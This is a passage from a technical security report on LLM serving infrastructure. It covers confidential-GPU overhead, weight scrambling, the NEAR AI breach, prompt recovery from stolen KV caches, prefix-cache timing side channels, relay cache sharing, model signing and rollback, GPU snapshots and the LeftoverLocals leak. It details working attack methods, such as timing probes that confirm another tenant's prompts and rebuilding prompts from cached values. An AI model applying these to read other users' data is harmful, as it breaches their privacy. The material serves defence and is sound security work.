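Confidential mode added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took only 4.51 milliseconds, so the fixed cost explains nearly all of the slowdown.

Yin and Wang traced the slowdown in a different vLLM test to copies instead of submissions. A group of 1,138 small copies into newly allocated memory took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32, which accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The two studies used different models and tools, so the exact division between copies and submissions is uncertain. In both studies, the slowdown came from how often data crossed the link, and almost none of it came from the GPU's arithmetic.

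Serving software makes this worse by trying to overlap tasks. vLLM normally sends the latest tokens back to the processor while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, copies that should run in the background make the program wait until they finish. The copies also queue behind one another, so the software spends time setting up overlap without getting any.

This also explains why a faster GPU can show a larger percentage loss. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on a B300. The B300 finishes its computations sooner, but the crossings take about as long on both GPUs.

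#### Which changes recover the speed

None of the following changes requires the operator to turn off encryption:

- **Stop trying to overlap copies.** A single vLLM setting raised the throughput of Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode. The loss fell from 21.5% to 9.2%.
- **Let a separate thread wait for the copy.** The main program can then prepare the next step. With 512 requests at once, this raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. Yin and Wang describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap, but these numbers show confidential mode reaching 92% of normal throughput, which closes about half of the gap. They also ran the test only once.
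- **Submit many GPU programs together.** CUDA can record a sequence of programs as a graph and submit it in one go. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode without graphs and 1.04 times as long with them.
- **Split the model across fewer GPUs.** Using four B200s instead of eight halved the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 to 1.5%, because less encrypted traffic crossed NVLink. The four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

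Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of under 1% on one GPU after combining a waiting thread with graphs and other patches. Their figure of 34–39% for standard software comes from a much smaller model, where a fixed delay is a larger share of each short step. Comparing the two figures therefore overstates the effect of the patches. In one test, though, the thread alone brought the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds back to 5.63, which is about normal.

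Some performance loss remains after tuning. On eight B200s, it was 14.4% when the model wrote only 256 tokens per answer, because processing the prompt causes heavy NVLink traffic and a short answer leaves little time to offset the resulting delay. Training on eight GPUs took 11–13% longer in the better-tuned configurations.

Yin and Wang reduced the time to load the 59 GiB of GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4. They spread the copies over eight CUDA contexts that they had prepared in advance, each with its own state on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid had only added threads within a single context when they concluded that encrypted copies can't get faster on one GPU.

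Even one context at 11.26 GB/s could have moved the file in under six seconds, so encryption was not the main reason the original load took so long. Both times are for confidential mode, so they don't show how much that mode adds to loading. Fast loading makes short key leases more practical, because a worker that has erased its weights can return to service within seconds.

### CloakLM

Many operators don't use confidential mode, and some GPUs don't support it. CloakLM is a software defence from the Georgia Institute of Technology that tries to make stolen weights hard to reassemble. Jain and colleagues built it into PyTorch and vLLM, where it does three things:

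1. It fills the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over the same link.
2. It loads the model's layers in random order, so their addresses no longer reveal which layer follows which.
3. It scatters each tensor over random 2 MB pages of GPU memory, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs.

After the pages are shuffled, the serving engine can still find the right ones through the GPU's address map, so it works as before. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, shuffling reduced the share of memory laid out contiguously from 91.41% to 2.38%. It took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow normal operation.

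CloakLM trusts the host's operating system and hypervisor, so it does not protect against an operator who controls them. It is meant to protect against someone outside the serving software who gets a raw copy of GPU memory or PCIe traffic, such as another tenant or a technician with a recording device.

#### Does scrambling make the weights useless?

Jain and colleagues want CloakLM to make reconstructing a model cost more than training an equivalent one. They tested it against an attacker who had a copy of GPU memory and knew the model's architecture and one correct answer. The attacker tried different page orders until the model produced that answer. This recovered models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed to recover even a 64 MB model in the same time when CloakLM was used.

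A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible orders. That is too many to try, which is consistent with the experiment's result. But the pages still contain the original weights as plaintext, and trained weights are not random numbers. If an attacker could use the contents to judge whether one page follows another, there would be only 32 × 31 = 992 ordered pairs to check. The experiment did not test such an attack, so it doesn't establish that reconstruction takes as much work as training.

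The GPU also needs its address map to find the pages. CloakLM's threat model excludes attackers who can read this map, but a complete copy of GPU memory may include it. Encrypting the weights instead of scrambling them would remove both weaknesses.

The PCIe test was weaker still, because Jain and colleagues emulated the recording device in software and used a small binary image classifier. CloakLM lowered the accuracy of the reconstructed classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. This shows that CloakLM defeats a reconstruction method that depends on the usual layout. It is still unknown whether it would protect a large language model from an attacker who expects scrambling.

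The extra traffic on the link increased the time needed to steal a 48 GB model from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. That could give an alarm time to work, but it would not stop a thief who goes unnoticed.

Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as a complement to confidential mode. Scrambling could help if someone probed a GPU's memory chips directly. The extra PCIe traffic is a poor fit, however, because it relies on the link being mostly idle, and in confidential mode that link is the bottleneck. Filling it would probably delay the small copies that every token depends on.

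### NEAR AI's breach

Hardware protection also doesn't prevent leaks through flaws in the serving software, whoever the operator is. In November 2026, NEAR AI, which offers inference inside trusted execution environments, suffered a breach in which a flaw in the serving engine SGLang exposed requests inside the protected environment. An attacker can exploit this kind of flaw without breaking the memory encryption or tapping a link, because the engine has to decrypt requests before it can answer them. Attestation doesn't reveal the flaw, since the flawed engine is the approved one.

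The engine also has access to the weights, so it is natural to ask whether a flaw that exposes requests exposes the weights too. That depends on what the flaw lets an outsider do:

| What the flaw allows | Requests | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving another user's data through the service | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Reading the engine's processor memory | Exposed | Exposed only where copies, or the key to the encrypted file, remain there |
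| Running code inside the engine | Exposed | Exposed, because the engine can read GPU memory |

The exposure of requests is consistent with all three rows, so by itself it does not show whether anyone read the weights. To find out, an investigator would have to establish whether the flaw allowed code to run or memory to leak, and how much data left the machine. If anyone could already download the affected model, its weights were not secret.

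The breach shows that a confidential virtual machine is too large a unit of protection when it contains an entire serving engine. Everything inside shares one boundary, including the code that parses untrusted requests and the process that maps the weights. Anthropic's proposed loader would put a second boundary between the two.

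## Caches and activations: what they reveal and who may reuse them

An engine that keeps its weights inside a confidential virtual machine can still expose users' prompts if it stores the KV cache elsewhere. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-throughput confidential services deliberately do this because the cache is so large. The machine's operator can then read the cache without breaking any protection.

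A KV cache contains no text, but the model computes it from text by a procedure that anyone with the weights can repeat. In each layer, token i gets a key and a value:

k = x W_K and v = x W_V

Here x is the token's activation vector as it enters the layer, and W_K and W_V are weight matrices. Most current models also rotate k by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the first layer, x is the token's row in a fixed table that comes with the model. In later layers, x also depends on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The same text therefore produces the same cache, apart from rounding errors.

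Activations are sensitive for the same reason. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states, which are the activations between layers. It also presents a method for recovering the exact prompt from the hidden states of a single layer.

### Rebuilding a prompt from stored values

Someone who has both the cache and the weights can recover the prompt one token at a time by computing what the cache would contain for each guessed token and comparing that with the actual cache. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt takes at most 100 million comparisons, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once would take up to 100,000 to the power of 1,000.

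Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 samples of real conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker had the cache of one layer and a set of weights, but could not observe the computation inside the GPU. The table shows how similar in meaning the recovered text was to the original. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers treat scores below 0.1 as no better than guessing. The ranges cover the first, middle and last layers.

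| Weights the attacker had | Without test prompts | With test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's (five models) | 0.449–0.918 | 0.983–1.000 |
| The base model's, against a fine-tuned version | 0.492–0.642 | 0.258–0.894 |
| A separately trained model's | 0.058–0.070 | 0.060–0.075 |

In the last column, the attacker could also send prompts and inspect the caches they produced, which made recovery almost perfect when the weights matched. Against the fine-tuned model, the score with test prompts was 0.894 in the first layer but only 0.258 in the middle one, a more mixed result than Luo and colleagues suggest when they call the attack highly effective there too. For the smallest model, recovery took about five seconds per layer on average, or about two seconds when the attacker skipped unlikely tokens.

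They also had the model continue from a stolen cache and repeat the earlier text. This required the cache of every layer and scored 0.58 on average, enough to reveal much of the meaning. They report that it still works after a system has dropped part of the cache to save space.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering inputs from activations deep inside a model. The recovered text was still close in meaning to the input even when enough random noise had been added to significantly damage the model's output.

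How much of this applies to a real serving system depends on several conditions:

- **Access to the stored values.** The service's operator has it, as does an intruder in the cache store. An eavesdropper between two vLLM machines has it too, unless the operator has added encryption.
- **Access to the weights.** The operator has these as well. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but an outsider who steals the cache of a closed model would also have to steal its weights.
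- **Enough time.** To get activations, which are short-lived, the attacker has to be present during the computation, as a company that runs some of a model's layers on another's behalf would be. The KV cache gives an attacker much longer.
- **A similar cache format.** The tests did not include the compressed caches of models such as DeepSeek-V4.1. Comparing guesses should still work if the attacker can compress each guess in the same way, but this needs testing.

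An untrustworthy operator meets the first three conditions for the KV cache, so the cache needs as much protection as the prompts if users want to hide their prompts from the operator.

### How prefix caching leaks through response times

A customer with no access to the stored values can still learn something from the service's response time. Since a token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens have the same cache for that part. An engine with prefix caching computes it once and uses it for both. The match has to be exact from the first token onwards. SGLang finds matches with a tree of cached prefixes, while vLLM divides prompts into blocks (16 tokens by default) and looks up each block's hash.

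OpenAI turns prompt caching on by default for supported models. According to its *Prompt Caching 201*, caching applies to prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, counts matches in steps of 128 tokens, and can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

Suppose two law firms, A and B, use the same service and share its cache. The engine processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second, and each request has a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds. Firm B has a draft contract and wants to find out whether anyone else is working on it.

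| Request | Tokens already cached | Tokens to compute | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the contract and a question, 4,000 tokens in all | 0 | 4,000 | 450 ms |
| B sends the contract and a different question | 3,900 | 100 | 60 ms |
| B sends an unrelated document of the same length | 0 | 4,000 | 450 ms |
| B sends its first request again | Nearly all | Nearly none | About 50 ms |

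B's first request is fast only because A had already sent the contract. B can conclude that someone who shares its cache sent it recently, but not who. B can't conclude anything from the last request, because B itself put that text in the cache.

B used only ordinary requests and never saw A's keys and values. The engine did not check whether B was allowed to reuse an entry it had made for A.

#### What the studies found

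In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 with random 5,000-token prompts. They compared 250 response times for prompts that should have been cached with 250 for prompts that could not have been. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed the only one of its models where the researchers had found such sharing.

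The audit also found that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into vectors, reused the cached beginning of a text even when the ending differed. This is possible only if the model processes each token without using the tokens after it, a detail of the architecture that OpenAI had not published.

Gu and colleagues could confirm a prompt they already had, but they could not recover an unknown one. To recover an unknown prompt, an attacker must repeatedly detect a single additional matching token, and one mistake makes every later guess invalid.

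Attacks have done better in the laboratory. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) used timing alone to identify the first token of a hidden name from 467 candidates. They succeeded for 92.4% of the names with a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-parameter one. The server handled one request at a time, which favours the attacker because other traffic doesn't affect the timings. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) likewise finds that the leak's strength depends on prefix length, model size, load and hardware. On Fireworks AI's public service, however, Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size, so laboratory figures don't reliably predict how much a particular provider leaks.

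Luo and colleagues dismiss timing attacks on caches with 16-token blocks as infeasible, because an attacker would have to guess all 16 tokens at once. This is right for random text but much less convincing for a form letter in which only a name is unknown, since the attacker already knows the rest of the block.

vLLM's developers do treat the leak as a vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives it a low severity score of 2.6 and lists it as patched in version 0.9.0. But the protection that vLLM now offers is optional, and all requests share one cache by default. Upgrading to a patched version is therefore not enough for a service with several tenants.

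#### Sharing through a relay

A provider can separate its customers correctly and still treat several companies as one customer when they connect through a relay, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. A relay gives each of its customers a separate key but often uses a single credential with the provider.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source relay programs with OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none of the programs tied a customer to a particular provider credential. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's cached prompts in all five programs and with both providers. The providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, so detection did not require timing measurements.

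They also tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, using only accounts they controlled. On 12 of 28 popular model listings, one account could detect the other's cache. On one route, this happened in all five trials when OpenRouter used its own credentials, and in none of five when each customer supplied its own. This difference suggests that the provider was separating customers and OpenRouter was undoing that separation.

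On another production relay, Sun and colleagues recovered a planted sequence of eight words using 258 requests, including controls. Each word had only four options, which gave 65,536 possible sequences. They estimate that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with a list of 2,048 words. They found no production service where arbitrary text could be recovered reliably. The more practical risk is that an attacker could confirm a guess, such as whether a leaked system prompt is genuine.

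A relay can't always fix this by getting more credentials. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional organisations only on request. Anthropic, on its own service, separates them by workspace and limits each organisation to 100 workspaces. A relay with more than 100 customers in one Anthropic organisation therefore has to put some of them in the same workspace.

### Who owns a cache entry

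When GPU memory fills up, an engine can discard old entries or move them to cheaper storage. An entry may go from the GPU to the server's main memory, then to disk, and finally to a store that many servers share, built with software such as Mooncake or LMCache. The typical arrangement is as follows:

| Where the entry is | Who owns it | Who can look it up | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The serving engine | Any request to that engine with a matching prefix | When the engine needs the space or stops |
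| Main memory | The engine or a separate cache process | Requests that reach that engine or process | When the owner needs the space or stops |
| Local disk | The account that runs the cache software | Any engine that may read the files | When the software deletes it, perhaps after several restarts |
| Shared store | The store's operator | Any worker that the store accepts | When the store's rules remove it, perhaps long after the worker has gone |

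The table doesn't record which user wrote the prompt, although the entry can reveal that user's text. Yan and Zhang point out that the rules for discarding entries are designed to improve performance rather than protect privacy. Entries that many people use stay longest, regardless of what they contain.

Moving an entry can also undo the separation between tenants. Suppose an engine looks up entries by tenant and text, but the shared store looks them up by text alone. Firm B's request would miss in GPU memory and then hit firm A's entry in the store. The response would be slower than a GPU hit but probably faster than recomputing the prompt. An operator who adds Mooncake or LMCache should test the whole path with two tenants, because testing the engine alone would not reveal this problem.

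The lookup also has to identify the model. Values computed with last week's weights aren't valid for this week's, but the engine could still use them without reporting an error. Sun and colleagues include the model and its deployment in their proposed lookup key to prevent this.

#### Expiry at commercial providers

When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it said it typically cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. Microsoft gives the same limits for in-memory caching on Azure and doesn't share caches between subscriptions. Both companies also offer extended caching, which at OpenAI lasts 24 hours. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, one customer claims that 24 hours has become the default, so the setting is worth checking.

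The one-hour limit runs from the last use, so it sets no maximum age. If someone sends the same prefix every few minutes, it could stay in the cache all day.

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that only members of the same organisation can access a shared cache. A company may still want to separate its own departments, because contractors in the same organisation as the legal team can test whether the lawyers have sent a particular document.

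Google's Gemini gives customers more control. Besides caching automatically, it lets customers create explicit cache objects, set their lifetimes and delete them.

### Comparing the defences

Yan and Zhang tested several defences, including their own, Mirage. The second column shows how often the timing attack on hidden names succeeded across three models, with up to 10,000 guesses allowed.

| Defence | Success of the timing attack | Does it hide stored values from someone inside the store? | What happens to reuse |
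|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2–92.4% | No | Everyone reuses everything |
| Separate cache for each tenant | 0.5–1.0% | Only if each tenant's storage is separate too | None between tenants |
| Secret salt | 0% | No | None between different salts |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | 0.5–2.0% | No | None for text classed as sensitive |
| Delayed responses (Mirage) | 0–0.2% | No | Full reuse, but some users wait longer |
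| Encryption | Not tested, but hits are still faster | Yes, if they lack the key | Only holders of the key can reuse |

#### Separate caches and salts

A salt is an extra value that the engine mixes into the lookup key. vLLM adds it to the hash of the first block, so requests with different salts can't share any part of a cached prefix. This separates tenants without dividing the memory into fixed portions.

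The salt has to be secret and hard to guess, because anyone who obtains another tenant's salt can again test for that tenant's prompts. vLLM recommends 256 random bits and warns against using an account name. An operator can give a whole company one salt so that its employees can reuse each other's cache entries.

In vLLM, the client sends the salt as a field in the request. If a service accepts that value, a thief can use a stolen salt, so the service should derive the salt from the authenticated account and overwrite what the client sent. Sun and colleagues tested this with one relay program and a similar field in OpenAI's service. Clients that chose the same value shared a cache in all three trials, but they shared it in none when the relay derived the value from each customer's identity. Each customer could still reuse its own entries. OpenAI does not present the field as an access control,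 so a relay can't count on it to keep working this way.

Both defences prevent all cache reuse between tenants. Yan and Zhang found that the defences increased the median wait for the first token by 44–46% for the 14-billion-parameter model. With another model under heavy load, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

#### Selective sharing

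Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Coding agents have weakened that assumption, because every user of the same agent version sends the same long instructions before the private part of the prompt. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public prefixes from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens.

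They therefore propose sharing only text that the operator has registered as public, and adding the customer's identity to the lookup key from the first private token onward. In a simulation with 5,713 requests, this raised the cost of input by 1.7–2.5% over full sharing, while complete separation made it 2.29 to 3.14 times as high. The simulation averaged fewer than two requests per conversation, so a customer that sends hundreds would probably lose less from complete separation, because it could keep reusing its own copy of the instructions.

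SafeKV uses a classifier to decide what is sensitive. If it mistakes a private prompt for a public one, other tenants can detect that prompt. *CachePrune* (2026) describes another system that tries to keep some sharing while protecting private text. A list of approved public templates is safer than a classifier, but it covers less text and someone has to maintain it.

#### Delayed responses

Mirage shares the whole cache but monitors for requests with many different continuations of the same sensitive prefix. When it detects them, it delays responses so that a cache hit takes as long as a miss. In one test, a legitimate user normally waited 150 milliseconds, but 418 milliseconds while someone was probing the same prefix. An attacker could therefore slow the service for others, though no more than if the prefix had not been in the cache.

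The delay hides only the timing of a cache hit. A customer can still detect the hit from a reported count of cached tokens or a discount for them. Yan and Zhang exclude leaks through token counts from their threat model, so a service using Mirage would also have to hide those counts.

#### Encryption

Encryption protects against someone who can read the store but doesn't have the key. If all workers share one key, any compromised worker can decrypt every tenant's entries. A separate key for each tenant prevents this, but also stops tenants from reusing each other's entries, as a salt does.

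Ordinary encryption seems fast enough for cache entries on disk or in a shared store, though Luo and colleagues consider it too slow for caches of tens or hundreds of gigabytes. With MiniMax's M2, a 4,096-token prompt produces about 1.04 GB of cache. At the 5 GB per second assumed earlier for one processor core, decrypting it takes about 0.2 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds on eight cores. The overhead is harder to accept when data would otherwise go straight from one GPU to another.

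Their alternative, KV-Cloak, multiplies the keys and values by secret matrices and shuffles the tokens within each block. They report that an attacker then recovers only noise instead of text, and that KV-Cloak usually adds less than 1% to response times. They also show that a simpler version without the shuffling fails against an attacker who can choose prompts and inspect the results. KV-Cloak has had far less scrutiny than a standard cipher, so an operator who can tolerate the decryption time should prefer the cipher.

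### Entries that return the wrong data

A shared cache can also give a user someone else's data. In vLLM, a client may label an image or recording with an identifier, which the engine uses in place of a hash of the file. If two clients use the same identifier for different images, both get results based on the image that arrived first. Someone who knows another client's identifier can use it to get answers about that client's image. Hashing the file, which is vLLM's default, avoids the problem.

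Semantic caches, which store complete answers and return them for later questions with a similar meaning, carry a similar risk. Noor and colleagues describe research in which an attacker planted entries so that other users received answers the attacker chose. Separating entries by tenant prevents this between tenants, because each tenant's questions can then match only its own entries.

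## Checkpoints, leftover data and deletion

Separating tenants controls who can look up a cache entry, but the entry's bytes can remain in freed memory, a saved image of the worker or a backup after the entry expires. Weights can also remain in these places. Engineers use "checkpoint" for several kinds of saved file with very different contents.

| Saved file | What it contains besides the weights | What it is for |
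|---|---|---|
| Weight file | The name, shape and number format of each tensor | Serving the model |
| Training checkpoint | Optimiser state, random-number state, the position in the training data, and sometimes prompts and answers | Resuming training |
| Snapshot of a running GPU process | Everything in the process's memory, which can include prompts, KV cache, passwords and keys | Starting workers quickly, or investigating an incident |

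Adam, a common optimiser (the part of a training program that adjusts the weights), keeps two running averages for every parameter. A typical training checkpoint stores these and a full-precision copy of the weights at four bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of MiniMax's M2, that is about 2.8 TB, compared with 230 GB for a weight file that stores one byte per parameter. The extra data lets a thief continue the training run where the owner stopped. A serving system doesn't need it, so the owner should export a plain weight file and keep the training checkpoint out of the model store.

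### Pickle and safetensors

PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, so loading a file from an untrusted source can run code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default accepts only tensors and a few simple types from such a file. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw allowed a crafted file to run code even with the option on.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because its files have no place for instructions. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. A loader can check that every position lies inside the file, and can read one tensor without reading the others.

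The format does not authenticate or encrypt the weights. Someone with write access can replace the numbers in a tensor with others of the same size, and the file will still load. The readable header also reveals much of the architecture.

Safetensors also doesn't cover the other files in a model's folder. Some models come with Python code for an unusual architecture, which a loader runs if the operator allows it. Training checkpoints often still use pickle for the optimiser state. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors usually requires opening the pickle once, so an operator should do the conversion on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

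### Signing a sharded model

A signature can supply the authentication that safetensors lacks. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a signing format that works with any type of model file. Suppose a model consists of 16 weight shards, an index that maps tensors to shards, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which makes 19 files:

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file and lists all 19 in a manifest.
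2. It signs the whole manifest once and stores the result in a separate file, so the weight files don't change.
3. The receiver specifies whose signature it expects.
4. The receiver's program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it has received, and compares them with the list.

Step 3 is easy to neglect, but it matters because an attacker can sign altered weights with their own key and produce a valid signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced *model-signing* 1.0, shows a verification command that includes the expected identity and the service that vouches for it. Sigstore signers log in to such a service instead of keeping a long-term key. The documentation for version 1.1.1 also lists signing with ordinary keys, certificates and hardware devices. These may suit an unreleased model better, because Sigstore normally records signatures in a public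 log.

The owner signs the manifest as a whole, so a mixture of shards from different versions fails verification. If the owner signed each shard separately, an attacker could combine nine shards from one version with seven from another, and each would pass.

Hashing 1 TB takes 500 seconds at 2 GB per second, about as long as the slow model load that LMSYS measured. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the library can hash files in parts, which several processor cores can do in parallel. A worker that loads only two shards could also verify the manifest's signature and then hash just those two, if its loader supports this. In either case, the worker must load the same bytes it hashed.

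### Why a valid signature does not stop a rollback

A signature shows that the owner approved the files at some time. It doesn't show that the owner still approves them. Suppose the owner releases version 8 because version 7 reveals private training data when users ask in a certain way. An attacker who can write to the model store, but has no signing key, could try several changes:

| What the attacker leaves in the store | Result of checking the signature |
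|---|---|
| Version 8 with one altered shard | Rejected |
| Version 8 with one shard from version 7 | Rejected |
| All of version 7, with its original signature | Accepted |

The last change is a rollback. A stronger signature wouldn't help, because version 7 is genuine. Revoking the signing key would block version 7, but also every good version the owner signed with it.

To detect a rollback, the worker needs current information from somewhere the attacker can't write. The scheduler could give each new worker the hash of the exact manifest it should load. Alternatively, the worker could get a minimum version number and reject anything lower. The signature then has to cover the version number, or the attacker could relabel version 7 as version 9.

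The two descriptions of the format differ on whether it can already hold a version number. Red Hat says it can include any metadata, such as the model's version, while OpenSSF lists custom fields as planned. Either way, an owner can put the version number in a small text file in the model's folder, because the manifest covers that file too.

A minimum version also blocks legitimate rollbacks. If version 8 is faulty and the operator wants version 6 back, the owner can sign version 6's weights again as version 9. The record of the minimum must not be on a disk that someone can restore from a backup, because restoring the disk would lower the minimum.

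### Encrypting stored weights

Signed weights are still readable. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting them in storage, preferably in hardware, and restricting access by role, but it doesn't specify how to manage the keys. The two-key arrangement described earlier works here. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key in the key management system encrypts, or "wraps", the data key.

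The encryption program should create a new data key for each version of the model and erase the unwrapped key after storing the wrapped copy. It encrypts the weights in pieces, and the cipher should also authenticate the model's version and each piece's number, so that nobody can swap or reorder pieces unnoticed.

If one master key wraps the data keys of every model, the owner can't destroy it without making all the models unreadable. A separate master key for each version lets the owner retire versions separately. This adds very little overhead, because only 32 bytes have to be wrapped for each version.

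A self-encrypting drive protects the weights if someone steals the drive. It does not replace this arrangement, because while the machine is running, the drive decrypts data for any program that has permission to read the file.

Encryption doesn't replace the signature either, since anyone with the data key can encrypt altered weights that decrypt without an error. If the owner signs the encrypted files, a store can verify them without the data key, but the owner has to sign them again whenever that key changes. Signing the weights before encryption is usually better, because the signature stays valid when the key changes and covers the bytes the worker will use.

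### Snapshots of a running GPU process

Operators save running processes mainly because starting an engine is slow. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* gives about one minute for an ordinary start and about 10 seconds for restoring a saved worker. NVIDIA's Dynamo software starts one worker, saves it once it is ready, and restores later workers from that snapshot.

Two programs do the saving. CRIU, which stands for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace, saves Linux processes, but it can't reach GPU memory by itself. CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* describes a plugin that calls NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for that part:

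1. cuda-checkpoint blocks new CUDA calls and lets work already submitted to the GPU finish.
2. It copies the contents of GPU memory into the server's main memory and releases the GPU.
3. CRIU writes the process to disk, including its memory, threads, open files and network connections.
4. On restoring, CRIU recreates the process, and cuda-checkpoint copies the saved contents back to a GPU of the same type.

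After step 2, the weights are in ordinary main memory, where the GPU's access controls no longer protect them. After step 3, they are in a file. If these steps run inside a confidential virtual machine, the weights leave the protected area as plaintext unless something encrypts the snapshot first.

#### Who can read the snapshot

A process that starts a checkpoint can get direct access to the weights. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documents an option for programs that store the data themselves. The caller gives the ID of the process to save, and the driver maps all of that process's GPU memory onto the caller's GPUs. The caller copies what it needs and reports that it has finished, and the driver then removes the mapping. The saved process can't use the GPU in the meantime. Restoring works the same way in reverse, so the caller can decide which weights the restored process will have.

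The reference describes no check on which processes a caller may checkpoint, and it lists no error for lack of permission. The operating system may still impose a check, so an operator should test whether an ordinary account can checkpoint another account's engine.

Several other parties may be able to read a finished snapshot:

- **The snapshot agent.** NVIDIA's agent runs with high privileges on each machine. According to NVIDIA's *snapshot agent*, it needs access to the host's processes, its network and its communication between processes. An intruder who controls the agent effectively controls the machine.
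- **Programs that share the volume.** Restoring on a different machine requires storage that many machines can read and write. Any program that mounts it could read the weights, and could replace the snapshot if its access isn't read-only.
- **Users of the image registry.** To restore a saved container in Kubernetes, the operator has to turn the snapshot into a container image, as CRIU explains. Everyone who can download that image gets the saved memory with it.

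Reading text out of a snapshot takes no special skill. CRIU's documentation describes a tool that searches each process's saved memory for a word or pattern. Investigators use it to find traces of an intrusion, but it would find passwords and prompts just as well.

Kubernetes restricts who can create a snapshot more tightly. *KEP-2008*, the proposal for its checkpointing feature, allows requests only from the machine itself, and usually only by cluster administrators. This restriction doesn't control who reads the file later.

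#### Making snapshots safer

The best time to take a snapshot is after the engine has loaded the weights but before it has processed any user's prompt. Dynamo takes its snapshot at this point. An investigator usually wants a snapshot of a worker in use instead, and should protect it as carefully as the prompts it contains.

The worker should also fetch its credentials only after it has been restored. Otherwise every restored copy has the same credentials, and revoking one copy's access means revoking access for all of them. Copies can also start with the same random-number generator state, which could make them generate identical encryption keys.

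A worker restored from a snapshot skips the loading step, including the check of the model's signature. An altered or outdated snapshot can therefore bring back weights that the loader would have rejected. The operator should encrypt and sign the snapshot like a model file, and have a trusted program verify it before every restoration.

### Remanence

Data that remain after a program has released the memory or disk space they were in are called remanence.

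#### LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a language model can leak data through a GPU's local memory, a small, fast area in each compute unit where programs put values they are about to use repeatedly. On some GPUs, this area wasn't cleared between programs, so a program could read what a different user's program had left there.

*LeftoverLocals*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 16 January 2024, describes tests of 11 devices from seven manufacturers. One program filled GPU local memory with a known number while another looked for that number in local memory it had never written to. The researchers found leaks on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, including between separate containers on the same machine. Google later reported leaks on some GPUs from Imagination.

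They then ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. About 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a program, or 181 MB over one query. This was far too little to steal the weights but enough to identify which public model was running. The input to the model's last layer was only about 4 KB and fit entirely in local memory. With that input and the public weights, the researchers could repeat the final calculation and recover the answer, with some words missing, repeated or wrong.

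The researchers made the attack easier by replacing the serving program's routine for this calculation with a more typical one, though they expected a more complicated method to work with the original. The attacker also had to run programs on the same GPU at the same time as the victim, which Trail of Bits thought unlikely at large cloud providers.

| Manufacturer | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
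| Apple | A17 and M3 chips fixed, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked on 10 January |
| AMD | Affected, with repairs under investigation |
| Qualcomm | Firmware 2.07 fixed some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in a driver release of December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Reported that their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No leak in the researchers' tests |

The fix is to clear local memory between programs, and the GPU has to finish the computation and the clearing as one step. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but it did so with a separate GPU program, which meant another user's program could run in between and read the data.

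Some repairs reached users slowly. Freexian's *CVE-2023-4969*, which tracks the flaw in the Linux distribution Debian, lists the firmware as fixed in Debian's testing version but still vulnerable in version 12, where Debian's developers had set the flaw aside as a minor issue. That status dates from December 2024 or later, almost a year after the disclosure.

#### Clearing GPU memory between users today

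LeftoverLocals affected a few megabytes of local memory, whereas the weights and KV cache are in the GPU's much larger main memory. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's confidential mode erases main memory before reuse.

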